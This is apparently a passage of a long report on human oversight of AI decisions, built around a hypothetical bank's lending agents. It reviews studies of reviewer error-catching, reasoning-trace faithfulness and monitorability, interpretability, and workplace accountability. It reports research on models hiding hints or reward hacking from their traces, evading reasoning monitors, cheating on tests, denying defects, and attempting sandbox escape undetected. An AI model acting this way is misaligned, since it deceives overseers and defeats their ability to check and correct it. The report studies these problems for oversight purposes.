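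Romanchuk and Bondar predicted that reviewers who see more green ticks will examine less of the work. These results fit the prediction but don't test it, because every participant had the checks. If the loan officer caught errors at the same 39% rate, the officer would stop about nine of the day's 23 flawed decisions, and the other 14 would reach applicants. The officer would probably catch fewer, because the programmers spent several times longer on each task than the officer has for a file.

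### Following an agent's steps

A person reviewing an agent's work may have to follow a long sequence of actions as well as judge the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its steps and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

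In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. As at the bank, the calculation was sound except for one wrong input.

The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They recognised wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A process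 owner who relied on reviewers' impressions of the display would therefore conclude that it had worked, even though the study didn't clearly show that it made their judgements more accurate.

### Whether explanations help

If the argument from opacity is right, reviewers should do better when they can see a model's reasoning. The strongest evidence for this comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and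 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Some of that gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a diagnosis alone. Showing the reasoning still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. This restriction also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

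The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify a model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice offer little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed its advice 30.4% of the time if they saw the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the standard output.

Reviewers can use an AI's reasoning to find a mistake when the mistake is written in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and showed it to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct traces. With text that set out a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%, although slightly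 more participants preferred this format to the plain one. The traces averaged about four steps, far fewer than an agent might take over a day's work. Still, the result suggests the officer could have caught a line such as "two income records found, using the older one" if the file had contained it.

Seeing a model's reasoning can also distract reviewers from what they know and the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also received a rating for personality fit, and the experimenters told them the AI did not have it. Participants decided on their own first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds.

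The extra rating raised participants' accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw none of the AI's reasoning, 16.2 points when they saw a short version, and 15.0 points when they saw a long version. People who saw either version agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew it lacked the most important fact. The loss of two or three points is modest, but human reviewers are often there to supply information the AI lacks. A loan officer might know, for example, that a local employer has just raised wages.

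*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a full trace, a summary and no trace. Its participants were high-school graduates, who received difficult science and mathematics problems that most could not solve themselves, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The five groups, of 25 people each, saw different material alongside the answers. The table's acceptance rates for wrong answers follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

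| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. Their judgement therefore improved overall, although the trace did not help them reject errors. This result is slightly more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion that they persuade people without informing them. Only the group that saw arguments on both sides accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers, but each group judged only about a hundred of those, so the six-point gap could easily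 be chance.

Evidence that appears to support a wrong answer may be more dangerous than reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an answer and citations from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support CORA, and in only eight of 23 where at least one did. The doctors judged whether a citation was supportive, so the experiment does not prove that the citations changed their minds. Some questions may have made the wrong answer look plausible.

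The same study casts doubt on whether human review always improves accuracy. Its counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer. They rejected 31 wrong answers, but also 61 correct ones on questions they had first got wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises other medical trials, which likewise found that doctors working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone. An organisation may still want a person to sign off so that somebody can answer for the decision, but it should measure whether that person's review also improves the decision.

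These experiments support only part of the argument from opacity. Reasoning helps reviewers who can check it against something, such as a problem statement or their own expertise, but it may just make other reviewers more willing to agree. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting a model's reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive. The experiments also don't test whether the reasoning was faithful, which matters more to an investigator than to someone who only needs to know if the answer is right.

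### From single decisions to long workflows

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The detection rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how many errors the loan officer would catch.

One reason is that experimenters plant many errors. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, compared with 9.6% of the bank's decisions. People who find an error every few minutes have more reason to keep looking than an officer who may see ten correct files in a row. However, Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, whereas an officer might lose their job over a bad one, and so might check more carefully.

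Almost all of these participants also judged each item separately, in a session of perhaps an hour. They could not learn over several months which of an agent's habits cause trouble, or grow bored with it. Few had to trace a fault back through several agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to testing a real workflow, but their participants reviewed one agent for about five minutes at a time. The experiments are more useful for comparisons, such as the finding that confident reviewers miss almost as much as hesitant ones, than for predicting how reviewers would do over a day of 240 applications.

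### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how ordinary people decide who was responsible once an error has got through. Participants in Britain and the United States, between 50 and 160 per experiment, read a story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each had caused the loss and how much blame each deserved. The ratings were separate, so blaming one party more did not require blaming the other less.

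| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders an AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A person asks an AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| An AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI orders a person to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| An AI asks a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

The first story is a case of misuse, and the next two are cases of misalignment, in which the AI does something harmful that nobody asked for. Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful method. But they judged people more harshly than AIs for the same conduct. A person who chose to hack received a rating of 94, and an AI that did so received 74. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role.

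Carro and Lagnado ran two further experiments that changed how many parties the story mentioned. The first added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants gave the developer a large causal role, and their ratings of the user fell while their ratings of the AI barely changed. The other experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. Each experiment recruited its own participants, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a company could make its managers look less responsible just by describing its system as a collection of parts.

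Bank hacking is a deliberate crime, however, while an agent that fetches an old record has made an ordinary mistake. None of the stories included a reviewer who had signed off the AI's work, so the experiments do not test Elish's claim that blame falls on the nearest human operator. Earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado cite had mixed results. People blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, blamed humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision on a farm. These findings describe how people assign blame, which may influence a jury or a newspaper, but not who deserves it.

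### Feeling responsible and having to justify

Reviewers may also feel less responsible when a machine does most of the work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of what makes drivers take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the situation to intervene. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over when something went wrong. The article infers that many users may feel encouraged to shun the responsibility to intervene. That goes beyond the result, which concerns what people intended to do, not what they did on the road. The more useful point for the bank is that an officer can sincerely accept responsibility for a refusal and still fail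 to check it.

Older research suggests that warning reviewers they will have to defend their decisions can help, depending on what they have to defend. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) found that people's judgement improved when they had to justify how they reached it, while answering only for how it turned out did not help and sometimes did harm. Both studies predate language models, which can write a fluent justification for the reviewer.

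That difference could matter a lot. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants had to write down why they thought an agent's answer was right or wrong. Several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. Everyone had to give a reason, so the study cannot show whether writing one made participants more careful, but the requirement did not stop some of them from relying on the agent's own account. A bank that wants its officer to justify the review could ask for facts that are not in the draft, such as the date on the income record and whether a newer one exists.

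## Measurements of how well written reasoning explains model behaviour

A bank could store the reasoning trace of every agent run. If an applicant disputes a refusal, the head of lending could read the trace and might find an orderly argument from the applicant's debts to the decision. That argument explains the refusal only if it reflects what led the agent to refuse. Researchers can test whether traces reflect the causes of decisions by introducing a known cause themselves, so they know what a faithful trace would contain.

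### Planting a cause and looking for it in the trace

Researchers usually test whether written reasoning is faithful by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with an added detail that might sway the answer. If the answer changes, the detail probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested whether models' written reasoning, or traces, mentioned hints that changed their answers to multiple-choice questions. One such hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of traces, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained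 a model on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of its traces.

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are only a starting point, but they show how much a reader can infer when a trace doesn't mention a cause. In the earlier example of the neighbourhood where the bank refuses too many people, the address caused about a third of the refusals. Suppose traces mention a real cause 25% of the time and never mention a false one. If the trace of a refusal doesn't mention the address, the chance that the address caused it falls only from 33% to 27%. If traces mentioned real causes 90% of the time, it would fall to about 5%. On the same assumptions, a trace that does mention the address shows that the address was a cause, so the head of lending can learn much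 more from what a trace contains than from what it leaves out.

As with rerunning a loan application, the test works only if someone thinks to change the relevant detail. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore combines it with two other kinds of evaluation. One uses problems with known solutions and checks whether the model took a valid path to the answer. The other tests whether someone reading the trace can predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. According to the paper's abstract, monitors that could read traces did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer traces were usually more informative. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding about length, because a long trace can reveal a lot about a model's behaviour and still omit a particular influence on it.

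These evaluations measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its trace, actions or internal activity. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists its purposes as detecting mistakes and unauthorised actions. A trace could be good enough for the bank to detect that an agent had used the wrong record, but not good enough for the bank to explain why to the applicant.

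### Whether the text does any of the work

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, argues that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation unless other evidence confirms it. Its experimental evidence includes tests with hints, as well as traces in which a wrong intermediate figure is followed by a right answer that could not have come from it. In those cases, the model corrected the error without writing down the correction. The paper also bases its argument on how these models work. A model processes information along many paths at once, and several of them may lead to the same answer, but a trace is a single sequence of sentences, so at best it describes some of what happened. Barez, Wu and colleagues still consider traces useful, but recommend that researchers check them by intervening on the model's computation.

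Some tasks, by contrast, require a model to write down part of its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several research institutes. A model of the usual design passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes. If a task needs a longer series of dependent steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. The trace then serves as working memory, so it must contain information that the model used. People can usually understand it because models learn from human text.

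Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to write reasoning down on hard tasks from the propensity to do so, which models also have on easier tasks but which is less dependable. They accept that a trace can omit relevant reasoning even when a task is hard. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and the practical issue is whether a given decision was hard enough that the model had to write its reasoning down.

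Anthropic found that traces mentioned hints even less often on the harder of its two question sets, probably because a model that uses a hint does not have to work out the answer. A model may need the trace as working memory to derive the answer to a difficult chemistry question, but it does not need it to copy an answer suggested by a professor.

Choosing between two income records is also easy, so an agent could pick the older one without writing anything about the choice. Its trace might still contain several accurate paragraphs about debt ratios. Reconciling three years of a company's accounts would be more likely to leave usable evidence, because the agent could hardly do it without writing down intermediate totals. The head of lending would therefore get the best traces for the most laborious decisions, which are not necessarily the ones customers dispute.

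In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut reasoning traces off at successive points, let the model continue many times from each point, and recorded how likely it was to reach its original answer. A passage counted as consequential if adding it changed that probability by more than ten percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, 42% of traces from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, contained at least one consequential passage. On everyday ethical judgements, only 15% of traces from a smaller version of the model did.

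The comparison is loose because the two models differ, and a trace could also influence the answer through many small changes that each fall below the threshold. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with the argument from necessity. Deciding whether someone is a good credit risk seems more like making an ethical judgement than solving a chemistry problem, so the bank should be wary of assuming that an agent reached its verdict through the reasons it wrote down.

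### Grading legibility and coverage

Researchers cannot read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning, so they cannot directly check its written reasoning against that computation. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two scores that anyone with access to the written reasoning can easily obtain. One measures legibility, and the other measures coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Another language model assigns both scores from 0 to 4, following a written guide.

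| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The reader can follow all of it | It contains every step needed to reach the answer |
| 3 | An occasional phrase is hard to understand | It contains most of the steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others do not | Several important steps are missing |
| 1 | Only small pieces make sense | It contains just a few of the relevant ideas |
| 0 | It is gibberish, or in the wrong language | It contains none of the reasoning |

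The scores are independent. A trace in a language the user cannot read could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. On multiple-choice questions, a trace that states the answer was a random guess also receives full marks for coverage, because it omits none of the reasoning. That seems right for accountability too, since a bank would find the sentence "two records found, picking one at random" useful.

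Anwar and colleagues later combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A trace that scores 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage gets 2, rather than the 2.5 an ordinary average would give. The formula penalises a trace that is easy to read but leaves out most of the reasoning, the kind most likely to mislead a busy reviewer.

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues tested five models on difficult benchmarks and scored their written reasoning for legibility and coverage, converting the scores to percentages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 99% on both measures, and Qwen3 235B scored lowest, with 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. The grading model also passed basic checks, giving lower coverage scores when the researchers deleted steps and lower legibility scores when they scrambled the wording.

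Two design choices limit what a bank can conclude from these results. Emmons and colleagues used only hard tasks, because on easy ones the trace may be a rationalisation unrelated to the computation. They also graded only correct answers, because a confused model writes confused text and they wanted to measure openness, not ability. Both choices suit the study's purpose, but the refusal based on an old income record was an easy decision that went wrong, so the study would have excluded it on both counts. Emmons and colleagues also say that their scores don't measure faithfulness, or even whether the trace agrees with the final output.

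Raw traces from training can be much harder to read. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) describes the work of Bronson Schoen, who reads them for Apollo Research, a safety organisation that works closely with OpenAI. As training went on, words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" appeared far more often than in normal English. Schoen estimates that they had roughly their usual meaning a third of the time and were otherwise too ambiguous to interpret. He says this is because nothing pressures the model to write standard English in its trace. A bank's investigator who found "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of an income calculation would have to guess whether it mattered.

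### What models can do without writing it down

The argument from necessity weakens as models get better at reasoning without text. This became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Just before the release, Marcus's *Red Alert* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was working on a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking, and called this crossing a safety red line. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described Astra as more capable than earlier models but also better at avoiding monitoring.

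*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into unmonitorability. He had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. So people on both sides valued readable reasoning but disagreed about whether anyone could still monitor Astra's reasoning.

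In December AISI published a partial measurement, which tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems solved by any previously tested model would take such a student about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the models ran.

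This is a large change in what Astra can do without writing. It does not measure how often Astra leaves reasoning out when it is free to write, so it does not show that Astra's traces are empty. With an older model, the bank could argue that a decision requiring 20 minutes of calculation must have left a record in the trace. It can no longer argue this about Astra, at least for mathematics.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, uses two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without a written trace. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can shape its trace when told to. A high score on either is a reason to rely less on traces.

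- Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that came out of it as better predictors also reasoned better without a trace.
- Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase controllability.
- Training on text that other models had generated could increase it too.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they become more intelligent. The finding about pretraining is perhaps the hardest to act on, because every developer wants models that predict text better, whereas a company could choose to avoid an unusual architecture.

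The finding about reinforcement learning is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces, and that controllability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. The November result is that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, though it may not always do so, which means developers can't count on further training to keep it low.

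AISI found a similar trend across the models it tests before release. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. Taylor's personal view at the time was that oversight was "not great, not terrible" and that people could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

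One of those properties resembles OpenAI's controllability. AISI told models to leave particular content out of their traces, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI limits the finding to models explicitly told to do this, and gives no figure for how common such omissions are in ordinary use. The bank's agents have not been told to leave out an applicant's address, so the result shows only that a long trace is somewhat better evidence than a short one, not that their traces are misleading.

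A log of actions is not an adequate substitute for a trace. In another AISI test, a model tried to get out of a simulated restricted environment while an automated monitor had access to its actions but not to what it wrote. In the least protected version of the test, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so the success rate across all runs was about 16%. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor detected nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. However, an agent that fetches the wrong income record takes a single ordinary action that looks just like fetching the right one.

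### How training changes what a trace contains

A 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Anwar and colleagues cite, found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning trace can keep misbehaving while its trace reveals less of the misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a trace for its style, brevity or inoffensive content might also make it less faithful, though they think such training could lead models to reason more safely. A manager who judged such a model by its traces could wrongly conclude that its behaviour had improved.

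A bank could cause this problem on a small scale if a designer saw "using the older record" in several traces and asked the supplier to train the agent until the phrase disappeared. The agent might stop writing the phrase but go on using old records. It would be safer to penalise the use of old records, which the bank can detect by comparing the file with the database, without penalising what the agent writes.

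There is also evidence that training can make traces more informative. Other researchers had seen monitorability rise by itself in the early stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju studied this rise in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) and found that it depends strongly on the training data, particularly on how varied the data is. Anwar and colleagues tried to increase monitorability deliberately.

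Their method rewards a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each with its own output. The reward for a trace is

reward = (1 / length of the output) × log(P(output | prompt, this trace) ÷ average of P(output | prompt, trace) over all the traces)

Suppose an agent writes four traces about one application, and one of them leads to a one-word refusal, so the output length is 1. The refusal has a probability of 0.9 after that trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average across all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or about 1.1. If the traces were so vague that the refusal was equally likely after each, the ratio would be 1 and the reward would be zero.

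Training does not tell the model which facts a monitor will look for, so the model has no particular monitor to satisfy. The method also focuses on the least informative traces and limits how much the model can change which outputs follow from a given trace. Without that limit, the model could earn the reward by inventing a code that only it understands.

| Model and task | Measure | Before | After |
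|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model that had learned to hide its cheating | Share of cheating that a monitor caught from the trace | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects | Share of false denials that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Model trained to write shorter traces | Combined legibility and coverage score, out of 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Ordinary model facing harmful requests | Monitor's accuracy in predicting whether the answer would be safe | 63.8% | 74.6% |

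Researchers had deliberately damaged the first three models, and the training repaired part or most of the damage. The model in the last row was undamaged and still improved, which is more encouraging for a company with an ordinary agent. Its accuracy figure weights safe and unsafe answers equally, so guessing would score 50%.

The improvement came from what Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its trace now shows what it is doing. In replacement, both its reasoning and its behaviour change. Much of the gain was replacement. The coding model cheated in 86% of its answers before the training and 27% afterwards, and the customer-service model's denials fell from 56% to 25%. These reductions are welcome, but replacement doesn't help a customer who wants to know about a past decision. If the bank retrained its lending agent, the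 refused applicant would still have only the old trace, because the clearer traces would describe the new model's reasons.

Anwar and colleagues also found signs that the traces became more faithful. The damaged coding model often described a general solution in its trace but then wrote a program that only contained the expected test answers. After training, the description matched the program more often. But on the benchmarks of harmful requests, the trace had no more influence on the answer than before, even though monitors could use it to predict the answer better.

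It is too early to weigh these results against the trends that OpenAI and AISI report. The largest model in the experiments was GPT-OSS-120B, which is much weaker than Astra. None of the tasks was a long agent run, and Anwar and colleagues expect the method to need more compute on such runs because it requires many alternative continuations. They also say that nobody yet knows whether the gains would survive further training. The experiments do establish that a fall in monitorability results partly from what developers choose to reward, so a developer cannot present it as inevitable.

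### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model's written reasoning is unreliable, an investigator could try to examine its computation directly. Each layer of the model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Its main attraction for accountability is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

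The simplest tool is a probe, a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some fact, such as whether an answer will be safe, from the activations. Anwar and colleagues compared probes with monitors that read the text of the same partial traces. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, before any special training, the probes scored 71%, 74% and 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The better of the two text monitors scored 64%, 68% and 65%. The activations therefore held some information that the monitor did not get from the text.

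A probe detects only what it has been trained to detect. The bank could rerun old applications with different addresses, mark the ones where the decision changed, and train a probe to recognise them. It could then use the probe to screen all 240 applications a day for signs that the address mattered. But the bank would need access to the model's activations, which companies that provide models over the internet do not usually give. A positive result could also be wrong, so the officer would still have to rerun the application to confirm it.

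Other methods try to trace the steps of a single computation. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The internal evidence contradicted this plausible explanation. An investigator would want a tool that can reveal such a discrepancy, but the paper reports that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Anthropic added that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse.

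Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes a December 2025 assessment by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, who thought that most current methods did poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complicated environments, agents and long traces. AI-heavy processes fit this description. An agent's work on one loan file, for example, may run to thousands of words, with database searches in between. Henry also observes that the published reports on the 2026 breach of Hugging Face contain no sign that anyone examined the model's internals, so the investigators worked mainly from what the agents had written.

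Korbak and colleagues also thought in 2025 that reliable tools for overseeing agents would need further research breakthroughs. For now, interpretability seems most useful for checking a specific suspicion about a short stretch of a run. An investigator who knows that the agent saw two income records, and when it chose one, might learn something from the activations at that moment. No published method can analyse a day's work by several agents and identify the reason for the result.

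### The version that customers read

Almost all of these measurements use the complete reasoning trace. Emmons and colleagues deliberately graded the internal text rather than the summaries users see, which restricted them to models whose internal text they could obtain. If a trace scored 99% for coverage, its summary might still score far lower. For example, if the real cause of a decision appears in 60% of traces and the summaries keep it in 70% of those cases, users would read about it only 42% of the time.

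Asking the model to fill in what is missing may not help. Techno 之王 reports that when users asked in a chat why the model kept writing "illusions", it replied that it had never used the word. An officer who asked a lending agent a similar question could get an equally confident denial of something in the stored trace. The answer would be of little use unless the officer could check the trace.

Korbak and colleagues point out that showing users the full reasoning text would let them notice and report problems, but would also put developers under pressure to make the text look safe, for legal reasons or to protect their reputation. Developers could then train models directly to produce such text, with the result that Baker and colleagues found. The position paper doesn't recommend for or against showing users the full text.

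One compromise is to give independent evaluators access, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends. It also recommends that developers publish four indicators: how natural the traces' text is, how faithful the traces are, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the traces help them detect it. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also urged developers to publish standardised scores. Some laws and codes now require reports on models, but a bank could not use a model's general score to judge how well the summaries explain its own loan decisions.

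A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications can measure how well the model's written summaries explain its decisions, even if the bank never sees a full trace. It could take a few hundred old applications, change one detail in each, such as the address or the date of the income record, and run both versions several times. Where the change reliably altered the decision, staff would check whether the summary mentioned that detail. If 30 of 100 such summaries mentioned it, the head of lending would know roughly how far to trust the summaries, and that she should not send them to applicants as the reason for a refusal. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

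## Workplace studies and surveys of who answers for AI decisions

Even if the bank tested its agents' summaries, an employee would still have to meet the refused applicant and explain the decision. Two workplace studies found employees doing this for decisions they had no power to make. For the first, *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers: six doctors, five bank employees and five people in management settings, from a recruiting director to crew members at a chain. All had used a decision-support AI system for at least three months. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at the worker's workplace, where the worker also demonstrated the system.

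### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Lee and colleagues asked who made each decision and who had to justify it or bear the consequences. They found AI in three roles.

| Role of the AI | Where | Who decides | What workers need explanations for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare | The worker | Checking the AI's suggestion against their own judgement |
| Arbiter | Finance | The AI | Telling a customer why, and what might change the result |
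| Manager | Management | The AI, unless someone argues against it | Challenging patterns in how the system directs work |

The bank employees worked with software that approved or refused loans. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another recalled two friends in similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell the one who was refused that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The managers thought the software had missed this context, but it gave them few ways to record an exception or change the result.

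Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". They call the mismatch between what the worker answers for and what the worker controls an "accountability-authority asymmetry". More explanation would address only part of this mismatch. A banker who knew why the software had refused someone after a medical bankruptcy could give a better answer, but would still have to defend a decision they thought was wrong.

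Whether an AI system is an assistant or a manager depends more on the organisation than on the software. Lee and colleagues classed a system that only made recommendations as a manager if the employer expected people to follow it and anyone who disagreed had to say why. The recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". On paper, the agents in the hypothetical bank are assistants, because the loan officer may reject any draft. They become closer to a manager if the officer can sign a draft with one click but has to write a note to the head of lending to reject it.

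Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Even if the five bank employees had been a random sample and all five had described the same problem, the share of such workers who have it could be as low as 55% (at that share, all five would have it about 5% of the time). Lee and colleagues chose the sectors for contrast, and each AI role appears mainly in one sector, so the bankers' difficulties might come from lending rather than the AI's role. They also interviewed no customers, system designers or senior decision-makers. The sessions took place by 2024, when the team published the other half of them, a design exercise, so the systems are older than most of today's agents.

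### Reasons the AI never gave

The second study, *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), found a similar arrangement at a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm, which makes it less likely that lending alone explains it. In each, management had given a decision to a predictive AI tool that staff could not easily overrule, but staff still had to present the results. The researchers interviewed people and watched them at work, for about 31 days at the bank and at least 170 at each of the other two.

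The bank introduced its tool in 2017. Loan consultants typed in a customer's data and clicked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of bullet points approximating the reasons. Consultants often found the page baffling. One consultant could not see how a person with an above-average income and no debts could have an "unstable financial situation".

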